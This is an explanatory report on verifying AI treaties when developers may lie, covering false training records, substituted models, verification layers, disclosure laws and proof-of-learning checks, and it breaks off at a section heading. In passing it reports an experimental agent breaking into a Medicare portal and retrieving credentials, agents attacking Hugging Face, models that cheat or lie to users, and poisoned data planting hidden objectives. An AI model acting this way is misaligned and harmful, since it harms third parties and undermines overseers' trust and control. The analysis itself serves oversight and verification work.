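# Verifying AI treaties when developers may lie about their AGI designs

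## What a treaty would have to check and how a developer could lie

Verifying an AI treaty means checking whether the parties keep to the limits they accepted. Those limits would apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match people across all intellectual tasks, or to the superintelligence that might follow it. No such treaty exists, though in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI, and six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Researchers are already working on verification because states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust that rivals are doing the same, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

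Suppose a treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. (One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total measures the size of a run.) A company declares a data centre with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, one training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and one purpose for the resulting model, which is to answer questions from hospital staff. An inspector can count the chips, read the training log and confirm that the model answers medical questions well, but she still can't tell whether the declaration is true. The company wrote the log, and it may use a different model from the one it shows her. The chips may also have had time for far more than the declared run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, 1,000 of them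 would need about twelve days, and the declared run would take about six. If the site has been drawing power for three months, the declaration leaves more than eighty days unexplained.

To make a large model, engineers first write a program that turns an input into an output using a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. In pre-training, the computer takes a piece of data, usually text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly towards a better prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In post-training, it trains the model further on narrower material so that the model follows instructions or solves problems. To run the model, an operator loads the resulting file of weights onto chips and gives the model inputs, and the weights normally don't change. Scher and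 colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, and stress that nobody can work out a model's goals by reading them.

Inspection covers a system's *design*, which is everything that determines what the system is: its code, training data, training procedure, computing used, resulting weights and intended use. The *developer* is the company or state project under inspection, and the *declaration* is its formal statement of what it has built, is building or is running. The *verifier* is the outside party that does the checking, whether a rival state, an international body or an auditor acting for either.

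### Three questions

A verifier would have to check whether the declaration is true, meaning that the developer did the work it describes and that this work produced this model. The verifier would also have to check whether the declaration is complete, or whether these chips, or chips somewhere else, also did other work. If the declaration is both true and complete, the verifier would still have to determine whether the declared system is safe.

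Baker and colleagues use a similar breakdown. If every declared use of large-scale computing complies with the rules, and there are no undeclared uses, then all uses comply. They split completeness in two, since undeclared work can happen at a known data centre or at a hidden one. They conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat needs to get past the checks on only one of these points and will pick the easiest.

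On safety, Baker and colleagues ask whether a model has the properties that a rule requires, such as a score below some threshold on a test for dangerous skills. They leave open whether such a rule captures the danger the treaty is meant to address. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says it thinks outsiders can check, today or soon, how much computing a developer uses and for what, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed an agreed testing procedure. It does not think anyone can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings. Truth and completeness are therefore easier to verify than safety, though between hostile states even they would require hardware that detects tampering. The board reports expert estimates for building checks into the chips themselves that range from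 two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Four lies and an honest mistake

A misrepresentation is a declaration that is false, incomplete, or true of a different system from the one in use. The simplest is a false training record. For example, the company trained the hospital model, but with more computing than it admits, on data it didn't declare, or with a technique that the treaty bans. An inspector can't rule this out by checking that the records are consistent, because the company could have made false records consistent.

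A developer could also keep a harmless model for inspections and falsely claim that it is the one doing the real work. The records describing that model may be accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts this substitution among the main difficulties of testing another country's systems. It proposes verifying that the code and weights being tested are the same as those in training or in use. Without that check, the verifier can't infer anything about the developer's conduct from a good test result.

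A secret project makes the company's declaration incomplete, even if every line in it is correct. The violation is in what the company left out, whether that is the eighty unexplained days or a second building. Inspectors will not find it by examining the declared run, however carefully they do so.

A hidden objective is a goal that a model acquired in training and that the developer has not disclosed or does not know about. Suppose the hospital model also favours one supplier's drugs, or behaves differently once it recognises a military network. If the developer intended this, its statement of purpose is a lie. But the code, data and FLOP count may all match what was declared and look normal to an inspector. Only an examination of the system itself could reveal the hidden objective, so this problem belongs with the question of safety.

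A developer may also be honest but wrong about its own system. The UN board notes that many properties of advanced models are hard to verify "even by their own developers". Scher and colleagues point to documented cases of models that cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. Interviews and whistleblowers are of little use here, because nobody at the company is hiding anything. A verifier that looks only for lies would pass this developer, even though its system could be just as dangerous as one with a deliberately planted goal.

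### What counts as robust to lying

A verification method is robust to lying if the verifier can check every statement its conclusion rests on against something the developer does not control. The hospital company's log does not meet this standard on its own. It comes closer if the verifier can rerun part of the training on machines it trusts and get the same result, or compare the claimed total with the reading from a power meter that the verifier built and sealed itself.

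Customs records, electricity grid data and the national regulator are all independent of a company that is deceiving its own government, but none of them are independent if the government is in on the lie. Scher and Thiergart assume this harder case, in which well-resourced states try to defeat the checks, and a treaty between great powers has to assume it too. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) likewise assume a party that is actively hiding something. They want detection to be likely and to come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. A method that exposes a secret project a year after it succeeds has failed, however solid the proof. The relevant period is the *breakout time*, which is how long a violator needs, from the start of cheating, to gain an advantage that others can no longer reverse.

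The verifier does not need to be certain, and Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level it might accept. It also does not always have to find the violation itself, because a developer with something to hide may refuse access, and a treaty can make refusal a breach in its own right. Nuclear inspectors already treat refusal as a sign of a breach.

### Six layers, and how to add them up

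Since no single method is likely to be good enough, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside the AI chips would record what the chips compute, in a form that the verifier can trust and analyse confidentially.
2. Network taps, which both sides have vetted, would sample the data passing between chips and compare it with what the declared work should produce.
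3. Analog sensors such as power meters would show roughly how much computing a site has done, while trusted machines rerun samples of the declared work (*recomputation*) to see whether the results match.
4. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a protected way to report violations, and a reason to do so.
5. Interviews would question staff directly and look for inconsistencies between their accounts.
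6. National intelligence agencies would gather their own evidence from human sources, intercepted signals and computer networks.

Each of the six layers could verify compliance by itself if fully built, according to a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, but all six are still designs. The paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed. By its own assessment, the layers involving staff could start fairly soon but are of unclear effectiveness, and cheats could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

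Several checks together can catch far more violations than one, provided they don't all fail in the same way. If three checks each miss 30% of violations and their failures are independent, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. If one trick defeats all three, together they still miss 30%, and the second and third checks add nothing.

Real checks will fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap, and even a small overlap makes a violation much more likely to escape all of them. Suppose that in one violation out of ten the cheat has a trick that beats every check at once, and that the failures are otherwise independent. If each check misses 30% of violations overall, it misses about 22% of the remaining ones. Together the three miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³, or about 11%, which is four times the 2.7% they would miss if they were fully independent.

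Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and the arithmetic depends heavily on that independence. Whistleblowing and interviews both rely on someone who knows about the lie and will not, or cannot, keep it up, so a small and loyal team weakens both. Taps and sensors also share a dependence, since both need trusted machines to analyse what they collect. Wasil and colleagues compare a good combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another.

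Stacking checks also helps only against the violation they target. Suppose three independent checks cover the training records, but only one check covers secret sites, and it misses 30% of them. A sensible developer who wanted to cheat would build a secret site and escape detection 30% of the time.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Among people who doubt that AI development can go on safely, the rationalist researchers have written the most fully specified treaty text. They are writers on AI risk associated with the web forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They were interested in the subject before today's models existed, as early work by Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong shows. Their best-known recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence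 built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, published their draft in November 2025. Its aim is to stop the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and to do so before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Its central limits are these:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
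| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, approved techniques only, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specially authorised exceptions |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
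| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Only in declared sites under monitoring |

The draft supports these limits with monitoring of chip factories, a ban on research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, interviews with researchers, and asylum for whistleblowers. It also allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places the inspected party did not offer. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. As a last resort, the draft authorises sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware.

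The approval process for inspections is a weak point in the MIRI draft. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. The draft compensates in part by passing everything the technical body learns to both countries, which run their own intelligence efforts in parallel. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book's companion text on the website If Anyone Builds It, whose writers acknowledge they "are not policymakers", gives the decision to a 15-seat council that votes by majority. This removes the veto but requires the two powers to submit to other states' votes.

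The limits are also very low compared with what the proposed methods can detect. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to detect thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months use 120,000 chip-days. The smallest banned run for a new model, 10²⁴ FLOP, takes under 12,000 chip-days by the MIRI team's own figures, or about a tenth as much. For further training of an older model, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP, or about a hundredth as much. Scher and colleagues concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may become "quite difficult", and their limit is 16 chips.

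### Halting development or approving designs

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. The limits are therefore set in FLOP, a count of operations that is a crude proxy for ability but can be measured.

Under a rule that halts development, the inspector has to establish that the hospital company did not use its chips, declared or undeclared, for a forbidden run. She does not have to decide whether the model is safe. A treaty could instead permit designs that an international body has approved, probably based on a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might work this way, but they built their analysis around computing limits because AI safety is too poorly understood. Under an approval rule, a false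 record, a substituted model, a hidden objective or an honest mistake can defeat the treaty. The verifier must also keep checking after approval that every running copy matches the approved model. The MIRI draft includes a small approval system for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where inspectors do have to judge code and data.

The halt would become harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years at that pace, what once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the threshold where monitoring begins. They therefore want to ban the research as well, though a research ban is much harder to check than a chip count. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware might pursue an alternative approach to AI unnoticed. Baker and colleagues doubt that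 any fixed limit can work indefinitely as computing needs fall. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while others prepare defences, which is a more modest aim than a halt lasting decades.

The simplicity of a halt also depends on existing models being harmless to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by running. Once a model can do that, stopping new training is no longer enough, and the verifier has to find out what the permitted models are being used for.

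## Disclosure requirements and the cost of a false statement

A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it is worth requiring because the developer must either admit a violation or deny it in specific terms. If the hospital company promises only to "comply with the treaty", almost nothing an inspector finds later will prove that it lied, but if it states that its 1,000 chips stood idle for the eighty days after the declared run, one electricity bill could prove that the statement was a lie.

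### What a declaration contains

A useful declaration has to be detailed enough to be wrong. The hospital company's might look like this:

| Item | What the company would state | What could later contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Location and power supply of every data centre it owns or rents | Grid records, satellite images |
| Chips | Type and serial numbers, with dates of purchase, sale and scrapping | The chip maker's sales records, a count on site |
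| Training runs | Dates, chips used and total FLOP of every run, including abandoned ones | Power readings, or recomputation |
| Code and data | The exact files used, and where the data came from | The files themselves, if the company fixed them in advance |
| Evaluation results | Every test, its result, and which copy of the model took it | A repeat of the test on the same weights |
| Incidents | What happened, when, and when the company found out | The victim's server logs, staff testimony |

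The entries for chips, running time, FLOP and power use also have to be consistent with one another. A company that understates one run therefore has to adjust several other entries to match, and other people hold some of the corresponding records.

None of this guarantees that a declaration is true. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They add that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The declaration should therefore list every test, including those the model failed. It should also be dated, and the developer should have a duty to update it, because a declaration can go out of date as quickly as an audit finding. Brundage and colleagues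 point out that developers change their systems so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Fixing the record with hash commitments

A developer that keeps its own records can rewrite them. A hash commitment prevents this without requiring the developer to reveal any secrets when it makes the commitment.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length, its fingerprint. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-page log or a terabyte of weights. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches a given fingerprint. Guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷. A developer that could prepare both files in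 advance would still need around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3 × 10³⁸. For comparison, the smallest new training run that the MIRI draft bans takes 10²⁴ operations.

For the hospital company's six-day run, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Before training starts, the company computes the fingerprints of its code, its training data and the model's random starting weights. It sends them to the verifier, who records the date.
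2. At the end of each day, the company saves a copy of the current weights and sends the fingerprint of that copy. The files themselves stay in the building.
3. Months later, an inspector picks a file, such as the weights from day four, and the company must produce it.
4. She computes the fingerprint herself and compares it with the one on record. If they differ, or the company says it has lost the file, the treaty can treat that as a breach.

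A verifier could guess the contents of a short or predictable file from its fingerprint. If the company committed only to a FLOP total, for example, the verifier could compute the fingerprint of every plausible total until one matched. To prevent this, the company joins a long random number *r* to the message *m* and hands over *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. It reveals *r* only when it opens the file. Storage is a modest burden. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, so the seven copies from this run would take up seven terabytes.

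A match proves that the company had this exact file by the recorded date. If a former employee reveals a year later that the training data included military material, the company can't produce a cleaned-up dataset and pass it off as the original. It had to commit to one version of events before it knew what an inspector would ask for or what a witness would say.

But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the file was ever true. If the company wrote a false log on the first day, the same false log will still match a year later. A match also doesn't show that the committed data and code produced the committed weights. To check that, the verifier would have to recompute part of the training between two saved copies of the weights. And if the company left out a training run, there is no fingerprint to compare. So commitments can help show that a declaration is true only when the verifier has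 other evidence, and they don't help show that it is complete.

### What the law requires

Developers already have to make some declarations, though mostly about how they manage risk. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of the design. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of most general-purpose models to document the model's architecture, training process, data sources and computing used, and to give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, test the model and report serious incidents. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

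The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report when they release a new model. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* explains that companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. These larger companies also send the state assessments of the risks from models they use internally. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks, how they manage them, or whether they follow their own framework.

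New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The main differences concern deadlines and outside checks:

| Law | Start | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No yearly audit, though the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
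| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly from January 2028 |

The New York start date comes from Mondaq, a legal news site. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that false statements and missing reports would carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois incident deadlines come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. The law also sets rules on what the auditor may see, how long the company keeps the results and what it publishes, according to LegiScan's *IL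 SB0315* (2026).

The American fines are a weak deterrent to lying. California's lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and it would have bought about 32 H100 chips at the 2025 price in the MIRI draft. If a company thought it had an even chance of getting away with a false statement, the expected fine would be $500,000. A stronger deterrent would have to come from other consequences of exposure, such as lawsuits, lost contracts or, under a treaty, intrusive inspections and sanctions.

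The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 also describes an exemption for false statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. This is sensible for a domestic law, since without it a company might say as little as possible. But it means that showing the statement was wrong is not enough for a prosecutor. The bill partly makes up for this by also penalising developers that fail to publish a required document or break their own framework, which is easier to prove than dishonesty.

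For a treaty, the coverage of these laws is a bigger problem than the fines. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is ten times the level at which the MIRI draft bans new training runs, and California's is a hundred times that level. The laws also make exceptions for the projects that a rival state would most want to know about. The EU law exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

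Companies are also still free to withhold much of what outsiders would need to know about automated AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list five kinds of information that companies should share: how AI progress works, how well AI can do particular research tasks, how far each company has automated its own research, how it manages the risks, and what values it trains its models to follow. They find that the law requires companies to disclose very little of this. They would make disclosure compulsory only for risk management, incidents and the documents describing intended model behaviour. Two bills in Congress would make some disclosure compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on the risks of internal use and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from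 June, would require reports on internal models that show they can greatly speed up AI research without anyone prompting them to.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, describes the law as dividing the work between companies, which design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies, which check it. The checking is less developed, since the report says California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

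Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that developers can report on and outsiders can verify and independently audit. This seems right for the process an honest company follows, and Illinois will start to test it in 2028. A company that lies to its auditor is harder to check. Brundage and colleagues think that only the highest of their four audit levels could rule out significant deception, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

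### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company would have internal controls to monitor its models, a team with the authority to make the controls work, an external auditor to assess both, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

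The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, notes that the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" only for promises to meet regularly and set standards. By law, the committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official thinks the accord leaves others to create those conditions.

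The Cato Institute is more optimistic, arguing that a public commitment lets the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, punish those that break their word. This could work if a company later makes a definite claim, such as that an auditor has approved its controls. It is hard to see how it would work for the accord's own text, since a company that never hires an auditor can still say it believes it should. The Cato Institute also likes that companies may choose their own auditors, with no government licence. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, which seems safer when a developer might lie.

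### How companies have kept earlier promises

The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well companies had documented those commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

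The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies work out at 17%.)

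A zero means that the team found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Scores can also be too high. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they didn't generate any, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct pointed the other way. The study therefore measures how much companies disclosed, and provides little evidence about whether the disclosures were true. With reporting mostly voluntary, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, more than a year after most of them had signed.

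### The Medicare breach

OpenAI, the company with the highest score, was also responsible for the best-documented late disclosure of 2026. In June it gave an experimental internal model a research question about Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was working as an agent, meaning that it could browse websites and run commands by itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

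| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieves non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email |
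| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not know about the breach during the 54 days up to 12 August. It found the breach only because it had started searching old records after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. If a treaty had required OpenAI to list its incidents on 1 July, it could have left this one out without lying. Finding such cases is also expensive. OpenAI later said that it was using about 7,000 chips and spending more than $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

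OpenAI then delayed for 29 days. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Australian parliament that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thinks it's better to inform people even with partial information. The government was responsible for some of the later delay. The news took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office, and a senior official at the agency planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. A treaty body can't assume that whoever receives a report will pass it on.

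It is less clear whether OpenAI also made a false statement. In its email of 10 September, it wrote that its review had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. On 28 September the company published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the apology lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The email may have been an honest summary of an unfinished review. Calling it a lie would require evidence that OpenAI's staff already knew about the credentials when they wrote it, and none has come out. The mistake still reached the responsible minister, in an 18 September briefing which repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials.

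The reporting laws might not have helped here. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Most categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A break-in at a statistics portal doesn't obviously fit any of them. The EU has a similar gap. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives an example of an incident that need not be reported because it caused no physical damage. The Commission has tried to close the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", but that wording seems to fit an attack on the developer better than an attack by its model. Australia is now considering a reporting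 duty, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

Even where a law applies, a reporting deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, gives a developer no reason to look for incidents. A treaty could address ignorance, delay and lying with separate duties. Developers would have to keep records of what their agents do and search them regularly, report what they find within days even if the facts are incomplete, and correct earlier statements as soon as they learn more. A verifier could establish a breach of any of these duties without having to prove intent.

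She would still depend heavily on the developer to tell her that an incident had happened. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written to the agency, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has asked why the government's own systems failed to detect it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Those reports cover only incidents that OpenAI found and chose to disclose, so they don't show how many others it missed or kept to itself.

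## Checking a declared training run against its records

A developer can hand over exactly the files it committed to and still be lying, because the code and data may not have produced the weights. An auditor can check this directly by rerunning the declared training and seeing whether it ends at the same weights. But that takes as much computing as the original run, and a government that audited everyone this way would need as much computing as all the developers combined, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to catch a false record by repeating only a small part of the training.

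### Snapshots and transcripts

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out how this could work between states that don't trust each other. (Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind. Its training took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the hospital company's declared run.) The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip briefly freezes the chip and takes a fingerprint of the share of the model's weights in its memory. The operator cannot alter the stored fingerprint.
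2. For every run, the developer keeps a *training transcript*, which consists of the training data in the order of use, the settings, and copies of the full weights saved along the way, known as checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, examines them for tampering and reads off the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. On machines that both sides trust, the verifier recomputes a few segments, meaning stretches of training between two checkpoints, and sees whether each one ends where the transcript says it should.

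Snapshots of the weights have to be taken at random moments, or an operator could load harmless weights just before each one. One chip's share of the weights is enough to identify a run, because it contains millions of numbers or more that all depend on the data and settings used up to that point, and nobody would arrive at the same numbers by chance.

The inspector also needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit gives a formula for the number of inspections needed, assuming each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days. For the hospital company's 1,000 chips, the formula gives about 75 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run that reached twice the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Snapshots from the first half of such a run wouldn't prove a violation, since the company could have stopped there. Shavit estimates that a treaty body would need about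 232 inspectors to enforce a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, across ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Lower thresholds require more inspections, so enforcing the MIRI limit would take about ten times as many inspectors as Shavit's estimate.

This guarantee covers only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell those jobs from AI training, so some chips would have to stay exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security hardware. The verifier also has to trust the chip maker's snapshot software and needs a reliable way to tell a true transcript from an invented one, a problem Shavit left open.

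### Telling a true history from an invented one

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the closest thing to a solution, though its method was meant to settle who trained a model when two parties both claim it.

The trainer hands over regular checkpoints, a list of the data that went into each training step, fingerprints of that data, and the settings. The verifier first runs a statistical test on the starting weights, which should look random. In the experiments, one image-recognition network failed this test after only seven training steps on average and a larger one after a single step. Then, for each pass through the data, the verifier recomputes the segments in which the weights changed most, because errors in an invented history are easiest to detect there. If every recomputed segment ends close enough to the next checkpoint, the verifier accepts the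 proof.

The method relies on training being easy to run but hard to reverse. A thief who has only the final weights would need to work out a plausible training path that leads to them, which Jia and colleagues argue takes at least as much computing as honest training.

A developer under a treaty is better placed to fake a training history than a thief is, because it trained the model and knows the true history. It may also be willing to spend more on the fake than the original run cost. Even against thieves, proof-of-learning is weaker than its inventors had hoped, since later researchers produced false histories that passed the original test. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists robustness to adversaries as an open problem. Passing the test therefore shows that the records are consistent with each other and makes a crude forgery unlikely, but it doesn't rule out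 a careful one.

A treaty can make forgery harder by taking choices away from the developer before training begins. Shavit suggests generating the starting weights from a short number, the seed, using a public procedure that the verifier can repeat. The developer would also commit to its data and settings in advance. To lie, it would then have to devise a false record that leads to the final weights before those weights exist.

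Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. In these cases, the run itself produces the training data, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand.

Many runs start from an existing model instead of random weights. For these runs, Jia and colleagues also require a proof for the earlier model and any model it came from. A model older than the treaty may lack the records needed for a proof. The verifier would then have to accept its weights as a starting point, along with any hidden objective they contain.

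### Checking the training data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call *proof-of-training-data*. A protocol meets it if the verifier will very probably accept a true account of the training data and very probably reject a false one, however much computing the developer could feasibly use to fake it. They offer a set of tests that examine a full training transcript and give the verifier reasons to believe or doubt it, but they don't claim that these tests meet the standard.

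The most original test uses a side effect of training. Just after a model has trained on a passage of text, it predicts that passage a little better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage then slowly fades. To measure it for a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier calculates

M(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on *d*),

where the loss is a score for how badly the model predicts something. If the company says it trained on *d* between day three and day four, M should jump between those two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in the Pythia family of small language models, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million.

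The same measurement gives an upper estimate of how much of the declared data the company left out. Suppose the inspector measures how much M rose for each of some unseen passages and finds the level below which the lowest 10% fall. Declared passages that the company never used should fall below that level about 10% of the time, like any other unseen text. If only 2% of all the declared passages fall below it, then at most about 20% (0.02 / 0.10) of them were left out of the training.

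Checking a declared training run against its records takes little computing, because the inspector only has to run the model on a sample of the data, not retrain it. Choi and colleagues estimate that their methods can use as little as 1.3% of the computing in the original run. In their experiments on two language models, the tests caught every known attack from the proof-of-learning research.

They acknowledge that the tests are not provably robust, and that a verifier who repeats only a small part of the work will almost certainly miss a change to just a few pieces of data. This is a serious gap if the worry is a hidden objective. An attack experiment cited in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,401 poisoned training examples, which would be about one in 700,000 in a dataset of a billion examples. The memorisation test also checks only whether the company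 used the data it declared, so a verifier needs recomputation to find out whether the company used other data as well.

### How many segments to check

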